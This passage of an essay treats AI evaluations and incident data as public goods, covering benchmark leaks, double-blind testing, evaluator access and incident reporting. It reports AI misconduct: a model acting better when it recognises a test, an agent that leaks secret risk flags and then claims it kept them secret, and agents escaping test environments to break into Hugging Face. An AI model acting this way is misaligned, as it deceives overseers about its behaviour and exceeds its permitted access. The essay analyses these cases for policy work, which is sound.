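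It is also weaker evidence than it looks that a test loses value through use. The problems in the test came from public code, and their fixes were online before the test existed, so some of the leakage would have happened even if OpenAI had never shared it.

The two defects made each other worse, because when a question is so faulty that having seen the answer is the surest way to pass, it favors models that have seen it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it.

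OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspect tasks, which two groups then reviewed. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the test), and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. Some faults made the test too easy because the checks accepted incomplete solutions.

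Errors also turned up in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote for the test and that Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps almost entirely private. Neither publication nor the practice of turning old software repairs into exam questions explains these errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

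Secrecy had protected those questions from leaks, but they still contained mistakes. The secrecy may even have helped the mistakes last, because outside mathematicians could not review the problems and report errors.

The remedy for leaks is to limit a test's use, but faults have to be repaired. A repair to a published test is itself a public good, but it is expensive. In OpenAI's two audits, the engineers alone did more than 2,200 expert reviews (138 problems with at least six reviewers each, and 286 with five). OpenAI had its own reasons to pay for them, but a small developer could reasonably have waited for someone else to pay.

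### Models that recognise a test

Training a model on the exact requests used to test whether it refuses dangerous ones makes it look safer than it is. Overestimating a model's safety is a worse mistake than overestimating its coding ability, which is what happens when a coding test leaks.

A model that has never seen the questions can also look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 in 2026, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations therefore could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Apollo could not rule out that the model would have behaved worse elsewhere, but it did not show that it would have. No one knows how reliably future models will recognise a well-designed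 test.

It is unclear how much sharing adds to this problem. A model trained on thousands of published test scenarios, and on papers that discuss them, would plausibly get better at spotting new ones. If so, even published methods lose a little value with use, and the table above is too favorable to them. Secrecy helps only partly, because a hidden question can still read like an exam question, with an invented company and a conveniently placed opportunity to misbehave. Testers can try to remove such cues by making scenarios more like ordinary work, and they can watch for signs that a model is treating the task as a test.

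### What secrecy costs

Any test whose questions matter involves a trade-off between how many people can use it and how long it stays accurate. Everybody can use a published test, but it stops working sooner. A held-out test lasts longer because its owner restricts access, which makes it a club good, and somebody has to decide who can use it.

Secrecy also makes a test harder to trust. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private testing, raises the problem of how anyone can check the quality of questions they are not allowed to see. Judging by FrontierMath, this seems to be a serious worry. Publishing a sample helps somewhat. Epoch AI has released twelve FrontierMath problems, but even if all twelve are good, people could infer little from them about the other 326.

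Replacing the questions regularly would ease both difficulties. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, calls for evaluations that change over time and for keeping test materials secure, so that developers can't game them. Each new set of questions makes whatever developers learned from the old scores useless. The owner can then publish the old set so that outsiders can check it for faults, though only after it has been used. But new questions take a lot of work to produce, and scores from different sets are hard to compare. OpenAI calls privately written and expertly marked tests "resource-intensive", and a FrontierMath problem can take a specialist days just to solve. If scores fall after a change of questions, the models may be worse or the questions harder. Keeping some questions from one set to the next helps to tell which, but those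 questions are then the most exposed.

Another remedy is to give the test to a custodian with no stake in the scores. FrontierMath shows how hard that is to arrange. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, although OpenAI's models are among those tested on it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI misused this access, but its rivals have to trust that it didn't. A government institute or a body funded by all the developers would be a better custodian.

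Even a perfectly neutral custodian has to give the model the test questions. If the model is open-weight, the custodian can download it and run the test in private. If it is closed, the custodian normally sends the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. The developer may promise not to keep them, or not to train on them, but the custodian cannot easily check, and a copy could end up in training data by accident.

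### Double-blind testing

In double-blind testing, the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the model's inner workings. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, rehearsed this with UK AISI and Anthropic. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the trial took under two hours to run once it was set up. It used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and biology questions that were already public, so neither side had secrets to protect.

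Trask and colleagues report what they believe is the first trial with real secrets on both sides. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished safety prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, and ran a separate test with Singapore's AI safety institute. The procedure is roughly this:

1. One party rents a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company running the computer cannot read it.
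2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of all the software it is running. Both parties check that it matches the software they agreed to.
3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions, over encrypted connections. Each may hide parts of its own code, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the tester only the overall results.
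5. The enclave shuts down, and the keys to its memory disappear.

The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost, so price is not much of an obstacle, but trust still is to some degree. Both sides rely on the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for each chip and writes low-level software that outsiders cannot inspect. Trask and colleagues accept that the protection could fail if the manufacturer and the cloud provider colluded. In their trial Google supplied both the cloud and the model, so the testers depended heavily on the chip makers being independent of Google. Renting the enclave from a different company would be an easy improvement.

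Double-blind testing prevents the largest leak, but each score still reveals a little about the test, so the reuse bounds still apply. It also doesn't fix faulty questions, and it makes them harder to notice because the developer can't see which ones its model failed. A model can still recognise that it is being tested. The tester also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one the public will get, and Beers and Toner list protection against swapping models as a feature yet to be added.

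If these problems prove manageable, many developers could take the same secret test without it losing much of its value. The test would then be about as close to non-rival as a set of questions can get, but it would still be excludable, because the tester could withhold the questions or the developer could withhold the model. Beers and Toner argue that developers can no longer cite privacy, security or intellectual property as conclusive reasons to turn outside researchers away. They also point out that the company could still say no in every trial they describe.

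## Who can have an AI system evaluated, and who sees the results?

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot once it is on sale. Testers need the developer's permission to test a closed model before its release, and the developer usually decides how long they have, what they can examine and how much they can publish. A serious evaluation also needs specialists, computing power and sometimes a secure place to work.

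### What an evaluation uses up

In December 2026, UK AISI published a test of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on one machine with no passwords for the network and had to take control of the Windows computers in the company's research division. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

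A university could afford dozens of runs at those prices, but it would struggle to build the network. UK AISI had help from SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Specialists like these can't give the same hour to two projects, and whoever employs them decides which project gets it. Their time is therefore rival and excludable, as is the computing power a run occupies.

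Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call technical staff UK AISI's "most critical asset" and warn the institute not to overstretch them. The institute pays less than private companies do, although Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (without giving a figure). Other countries have less technical capacity. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in institutions.

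Independent evaluators also work with small teams. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months at most. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research group Transluce, describes a six-week visit.

Some evaluations need secure rooms and people with security clearances, because tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers can draw on classified material. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn against overestimating this need in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* Much of the work on biological risk, such as testing how well a model helps someone troubleshoot a laboratory method, requires no clearance.

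Access to an unreleased model is less rival than the rest. A second tester doesn't take the model away from the first, but does use the developer's computers and engineers' time, and adds another chance of a leak. There may also be only a few weeks before release to fit everyone in. However, access is completely excludable, and that has mattered more in practice.

### Who lets the testers in

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 that goodwill was not enough, because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. The US government dropped the request in October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, and the institute regained access after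 17 days.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident that testing would continue. But he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Anthropic had kept the latest version of its Mythos model from the institute without explaining why, so outsiders can't tell whether the company or the US government made that decision.

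In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators deeper, "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task, using tools such as a web browser.) In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

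According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the firms can see saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk with the researchers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will publish what it finds, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

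Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how a developer can influence what the public learns. Apollo will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

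Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the records, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but not that the monitoring system had been off.

Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask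 to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The critics seem to be right about the promise, since an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. The assessors will still see far more than a tester who can only send questions to a finished model.

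### What the evaluators could not examine

In the Zero Energy test, UK AISI could study OpenAI's models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary users of a closed model can't do. Most of the test's limits came from the network. Its computers had automatic protection, but there were no security staff to notice an intruder. UK AISI turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly on simulated machines. The network also had no cloud services or real users. A configuration error let the models pose as machines already inside the network.

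The test therefore shows that the models can find their way through a hardened network on their own, but not that they could evade a competent security team. UK AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Because UK AISI published these limits with the result, outsiders can take them into account.

Permission to read a developer's records is much less useful without enough time to read them, and the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had too little. OpenAI first gave two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit two days at its offices, and later invited them back, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents'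 reports often missed key details or were wrong.

### Who should write the tests

Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish four arrangements for writing evaluations. A government institute can write its own, write them jointly with contractors, or fund an outside group to write them independently. A company or foundation can also fund such a group. In the fourth arrangement, the developer writes the evaluations.

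Developers have the strongest conflict of interest, because they profit if their models look safe. They also have much of the expertise and data, and can often do the evaluation most cheaply. A dishonest developer could write an easy test, or even train a model to hide a particular ability when tested for it, which researchers have shown is possible.

Outside groups are freer to experiment and can check one another's results. But if they rely on developers for fees, they could lose a customer by writing a harsh report. A group that takes no fees can still worry that it won be invited back. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may help more with the pressure from fees than with the worry about future invitations. Contractors who work with an institute face similar pressures if they also want work from developers, although the institute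 can supervise them more closely.

Thurnherr and colleagues count independence among the advantages of an institute that writes its own tests. Such an institute is financially independent of developers, but if it needs their goodwill, it has some reason not to annoy them. The UK AI Security Institute states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. This may simply be its remit, but it would be a sensible position for any institute that developers could deny access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to help British testing firms win business, which would give it a stake in the success of firms whose standards it was helping to set.

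No arrangement is best for every evaluation. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest asking first who can write a given evaluation, and then which of them is best suited to do it. If a danger is urgent and no good evaluation exists, whoever can write one fastest should do so. If the stakes are high and both developers and outside groups have reasons to be lenient, public bodies should play a larger part.

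### The international network

Government institutes can share some of the work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has held three joint testing exercises, the first in November 2024 and the second in February 2025. The third covered AI agents, and its results came out in July 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States, which hosted the network's first meeting, is not listed, though the list may be incomplete.

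The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the UK, Singapore and Japan as the leaders of the third exercise. One part covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the other cybersecurity. The main purpose was to find better ways of testing agents, and some of the most useful findings were about the tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that many of the tasks contained obviously fake details, such as the address bob@example.com. Agents tended to assume the situation was artificial. They also had trouble handling sensitive data when nobody was attacking them.

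### Singapore and Korea test for leaks

The Singapore and Korean institutes followed this up together. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for 12 office, customer-service and personal tasks, six from each institute. In one, an assistant has to arrange a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes say the assistant's employer may sue the other company, and only the employer's own staff should receive that part.

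Each run worked like this:

1. The agent chose a step, used a tool such as email or a calendar, read the result and continued until it finished or reached a limit.
2. A second model played the user and answered the agent's questions.
3. That second model, with new instructions, read the full record and answered yes-or-no questions about whether the agent had done the job correctly and handled the data safely. Each task had between 5 and 15 such criteria.
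4. If the agent never reached the point where it could have leaked something, the criterion for that leak didn't count. An agent that sends no email can't leak by email.

Each institute built its own setup and ran every task ten times with each of three models, making 720 runs. People then checked a tenth of the records. The average run took between half a minute and 13 minutes, depending on the task, model and setup, so computing was a small part of the effort. The Singapore institute found that writing good criteria was slow and difficult.

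The table shows the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion, for both correctness and safety.

| Tasks from | Model | Singapore's setup | Korea's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

None of the models was reliable, although most failed runs broke only a few criteria. A model could also do the job well and still be unsafe. When a pushy customer demanded supplier details in Singapore's setup, models A and C broke at least one safety rule in every run, even though they did everything else right. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, then pasted them into its message to the customer. It recorded that it had kept them secret, so a tester who relied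 on the agent's own account would have passed it.

Baek and colleagues stress how much the scores varied between the two setups, but on this measure five of the six pairs are within five percentage points, which is rather good for separately built tests. In the sixth, Model B completed 35 of 60 runs perfectly on Singapore's tasks in one setup and only 21 of 60 in the other. Almost all of the difference came from mistakes in doing the job rather than from leaks. A regulator who saw only one institute's figure could form quite a different view of the model depending on which institute it came from.

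The grading may also be unreliable. In an earlier round, which used different models and 11 tasks, human checkers disagreed with the automatic judge on 18% of safety criteria in the records they checked. One common mistake was to count it as a leak when an agent read sensitive information but told nobody.

The institutes reached all three models through ordinary online services, so they didn't depend on early access. But they followed the network's practice of anonymising models, so the public knows the models only as A, B and C. A company choosing an agent for its personnel department can learn that agents often leak data, but not which one to avoid. Singapore published its tasks and testing software after the earlier round, so others can run them on models they are willing to name, though the results will become less reliable once developers train on the tasks.

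### Testing without permission

Independent researchers can look for faults in released models without an invitation, but this may carry legal risk. A developer's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a broad reading of either could cover ordinary safety research. Longpre and Appel say in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers therefore don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several.

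Their article summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules (a "safe harbour"). They would also offer rewards for reporting safety problems, as well as the security bugs that most such schemes cover. Researchers would use a standard form to report which system they tested, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and, where relevant, how often it happens. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the report to every company affected and, after a delay, to the public.

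The center is probably the most valuable part. A researcher who finds a trick that defeats several companies' models has little reason to contact every company, and the first company to hear about it has little reason to tell its rivals. Before its public release, the report would be a club good shared by the companies that need to fix the problem. On release it would become a public good, by which time it would be less useful to attackers.

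The safe harbour offers limited protection because the developer writes the rules that researchers have to follow. A company can waive only its own claims, so its promise wouldn't protect a researcher from prosecution. The safe harbour also wouldn't give researchers access to unreleased models.

### What reaches the public

Evaluating a model is a private good when one developer or government commissions it. It is closer to a club good when members of the international network share the work and learn from one another's methods. The findings become a public good only once somebody publishes them in enough detail to be useful.

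AI safety bodies do not always publish their work. The US government set up a consortium in 2024 to advise on measuring AI safety, and it grew to about 280 members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency in charge had shared no public records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Finlay (2026) argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that openness makes scientific progress easier to verify, and wants the international network to work with the UN's scientific panel on AI.

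A secret finding can still help the public. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release. If a developer fixes one in time, all the model's users are safer, even if they never hear about it. But if the developer doesn't fix it, or fixes it badly, users have no way of knowing.

Published findings also go out of date. A reader who knew only that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt on Zero Energy would have badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra. Somebody has to keep paying for new evaluations, and evaluators can't charge readers of free reports, so it is harder for them to do without developers' money.

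## Is incident data a public good, and why is so little of it shared?

The lesson from an AI failure becomes a public good once someone publishes it. But the evidence behind it usually belongs to the company whose system failed, and that company has several reasons to keep the evidence private.

### Four layers of incident data

"Incident data" covers four things. Raw logs record what a system did step by step, including the instructions it received and the tools it used. The company's report explains what happened, why, and what the company has changed. An anonymised record leaves out the names and puts the event into standard categories, so that people can compare it with other events. The general lesson may fit into one sentence, such as "check that the test computers are cut off from the internet".

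| Layer | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can its holder shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw logs** | No | Yes | Club good, usually with one member |
| **Company's report** | No | Not after publication | Club good until publication, then public good |
| **Anonymised record** | No | Yes in a members' database, no in an open one | Club good or public good |
| **General lesson** | No | Not after publication | Public good |

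An incident record stays useful no matter how many people read it, unlike a test, which can become less useful with repeated use. But companies may have to repair the fault a record describes before it can be published.

The general lesson from an incident is much safer to share than the logs, which can include passwords and customers' data that even a generous company would hesitate to publish. But a one-sentence lesson contains too little for outsiders to check whether the company has understood its own failure. Anonymising the record is a compromise, but it works badly when there are only a few companies. By August 2026, a record stating that "a developer's agents" had broken into a website that hosts AI models would not have hidden OpenAI's name from anyone who followed the news.

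### What the public databases collect

The AI Incident Database is one of the best-known collections of incident data. Its founder, Sean McGregor (2026), writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began work on it in late 2018 because companies were repeating the same mistakes and nobody had built a shared record of them. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, editors filter them, and anyone can read the result. Most of the top contributors come from civil society, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched its own monitor in 2023, which searches the web for news reports of AI incidents and classifies them.

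Both collections are public goods, and people use them. The Guardian, for example, relied on the database's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud, in which criminals use AI to imitate real people, had reached an industrial scale. But the number of records in such a collection is a poor measure of how often AI systems fail, because it can rise when journalists become more interested in AI, even if the systems are no less reliable.

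The press is good at finding events with a visible victim but much worse at finding near misses, which often leave no trace outside a company's logs. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that "an agent that probes a boundary and fails never gets published". He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because other companies running similar systems could watch for the same behaviour. He adds that the usual channels for reporting security bugs don't suit near misses, since there may be no faulty code to fix.

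News reports also seldom give causes. Wei and Heim conclude that the independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that they lack industry support. They looked at nine safety-critical American industries, including nuclear power, dams and pharmaceuticals, and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

Coverage is better in one of their examples, collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. A study estimated that 91% of these collisions reached the US aviation regulator's database. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that the regulator had already received from someone else. Several people can see the marks a bird strike may leave on an aircraft, but when an AI agent tries to get past an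 access restriction and gives up, the only evidence is in the logs.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the best-documented AI incident so far. The information came out in stages:

- **May:** The behaviour that later led to the break-in appeared in OpenAI's research environment, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's own findings.
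- **The weeks before the break-in:** OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intruder earlier that week. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system that had reached some internal datasets and credentials.
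- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) gives this date.
- **5 August:** OpenAI presented a timeline at Black Hat, a security conference.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026).

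For several days, Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but not who was behind it. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company had not determined which model was involved, or whether it was one that anyone could download. OpenAI had the missing information in its own records. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they were no longer valid.

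Each side's evidence also helped people check the other's. OpenAI had said its models were only trying to solve the test they had been given. Hugging Face then published a technical account based on its own investigation. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the account, agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI corrected its description of the incident several times, adding, for instance, that the models had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach defends these revisions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, arguing that the failure would have been to change the claims silently. That seems right, because if companies expect ridicule for every correction, they will wait until they are certain before sharing what they know, and other companies with the same problem will get the information later.

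The public learned of the break-in within days but didn't learn of the warning signs until 26 August, about three months after the behaviour first appeared. Hugging Face had good reason to investigate the break-in and was free to publish what it found. No outsider had noticed the earlier escapes. The model mainly responsible was for internal use only, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so independent testers couldn't have come across the behaviour by using OpenAI's products.

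The published reports have gaps too. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so for the earlier weeks the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That may well be true, but readers can't check it without the logs.

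### Did one disclosure lead to others?

On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during evaluations. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Meta and Google also said that their AI had hacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

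If OpenAI's announcement made other companies search their records, it would be a striking example of incident data serving as a public good. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on an article about incident reporting, claims that Anthropic "wasn't even looking at their own logs until OpenAI's disclosure". He cites no evidence. The order of events fits his claim, but it fits equally well with the possibility that the companies already knew about their own incidents and found them easier to admit after a rival had gone first.

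Under either explanation, the first disclosure would have benefited outsiders in ways that OpenAI had little reason to count. Other developers learned what to look for if they hadn't already looked. If they knew about the problem and had stayed silent, the disclosure made it easier for them to be honest. The difference matters for policy because a company that hasn't looked needs better monitoring and a description of the problem, while one that knows and stays silent needs a reason to disclose it.

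### Why companies keep quiet

McGregor attributes the lack of sharing mainly to legal risk. People who sue a company for damages have to show that they were harmed, and an incident report is a written record of harm. They can demand such records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each party has to hand over relevant documents. The more candid and detailed the report, the more useful it is to plaintiffs. He points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome.

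This explanation is persuasive but can't be complete. McGregor has wanted companies to contribute since 2018, and he describes the spread of product liability to the digital world as recent, so companies had other reasons to stay quiet before that.

Reputation is an obvious reason companies don't share incident data. Customers may reasonably avoid the only company that admits to a fault, even if its competitors have kept quiet about the same one. Competition is another reason, because a report that explains how to prevent a failure saves rivals the work of finding out for themselves. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, acknowledges in Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) that there will always be somebody who asks whether sharing is "the best thing for my company".

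Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm, and discovery sometimes brings out records they would never have volunteered. A law that protected every incident report from the courts would therefore help engineers but hurt victims. Wei and Heim describe this as a conflict between learning from incidents and holding companies responsible for them. They note that few reporting systems attempt both, and suggest that each may need its own system.

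McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. The advice is realistic and would probably make each company's products safer. But the knowledge would stay inside each company, so even if all of them followed the advice perfectly, each would still learn mainly from its own failures.

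### Should governments start with security?

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents. They already know how to collect reports of software vulnerabilities, and companies object less to that than to a register of the harm their products do. He says such a register could "increase the liabilities of powerful corporate actors" and expects a hard political fight over it. A bill before the US Congress, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of incidents and create a way to report them to the federal government. Some laws already require companies to report the most serious cases.

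A record limited to security incidents would include the break-in at Hugging Face and probably McGregor's example of criminals using a deepfake to get past a bank's identity check. It would leave out another of McGregor's examples, a teenager whose suicide an AI companion had allegedly influenced, because nobody broke into anything. Wei and Heim mention an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code, which would not be a security breach if the system had permission to edit the code. Most harm to mental health and most violations of civil liberties would also be missing.

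These omissions are worse than they may look, because a security-only record would leave out the people who benefit most from pooled records. The victim of a harmful conversation or a wrong decision is often one person, who can't tell whether the same thing has happened to anyone else. Security incidents often affect another company, which has engineers who can investigate and a website where it can publish what they find.

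McGregor is open about this and wants governments to expand the record later. He also asks them to label it clearly as security data, so that nobody mistakes it for a complete list of what goes wrong with AI. His plan is better than waiting for agreement on everything. But the expansion may never happen, because the companies that were comfortable with the first stage will have the same reasons to resist the second.

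### How aviation gets people to report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no way to send a detailed warning to other airlines' pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this accident.

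The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but NASA, the American space agency, runs it. The FAA chose this arrangement because people would be more willing to send reports to somebody who couldn't punish them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in a flight describes what went wrong, online or by post.
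2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a continuing danger, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA can send a warning to whoever is able to fix it, without identifying the reporter.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and removes that information from its own files.
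4. Analysts combine reports of the same event and select some for detailed study. Those go into a public database without identifying details, and NASA destroys the originals.
5. NASA publishes extracts in a free monthly newsletter, CALLBACK.

The FAA adds an incentive by letting people who broke a rule and reported it to NASA avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although it may still record a violation. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have reported it within ten days of when it happened or when they knew or should have known about it. The FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence do not qualify.

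NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026, a fairly quiet month, it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. CALLBACK typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. The programme averaged only about 400 reports a month at first, so a new reporting system for AI could start slowly and still succeed.

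Many of the improvements are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint, enlarge and move an X on the pavement, so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an open one. NASA says the system also contributed to larger changes, such as the 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit at critical moments.

NASA acknowledges that it is hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports is also a bad measure of danger, because it rises when people become more willing to report. But the system clearly gets many people to describe their own mistakes. Each pilot's report is confidential, but the database and the newsletter are as close to public goods as information can be.

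### What would be different for AI

The people who report aviation incidents to NASA are usually individuals worried about their licences, whereas the logs of AI incidents are usually held by companies worried about lawsuits. The FAA's promise of immunity covers only the FAA's own penalties, so it doesn't stop anyone from suing an airline, and it excludes accidents. Copying the scheme for AI would therefore give developers much less protection than the word "immunity" suggests.

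Anonymity would also be harder to provide. A report from one of many thousands of pilots is difficult to trace, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. Two details about the system might be enough to identify the developer.

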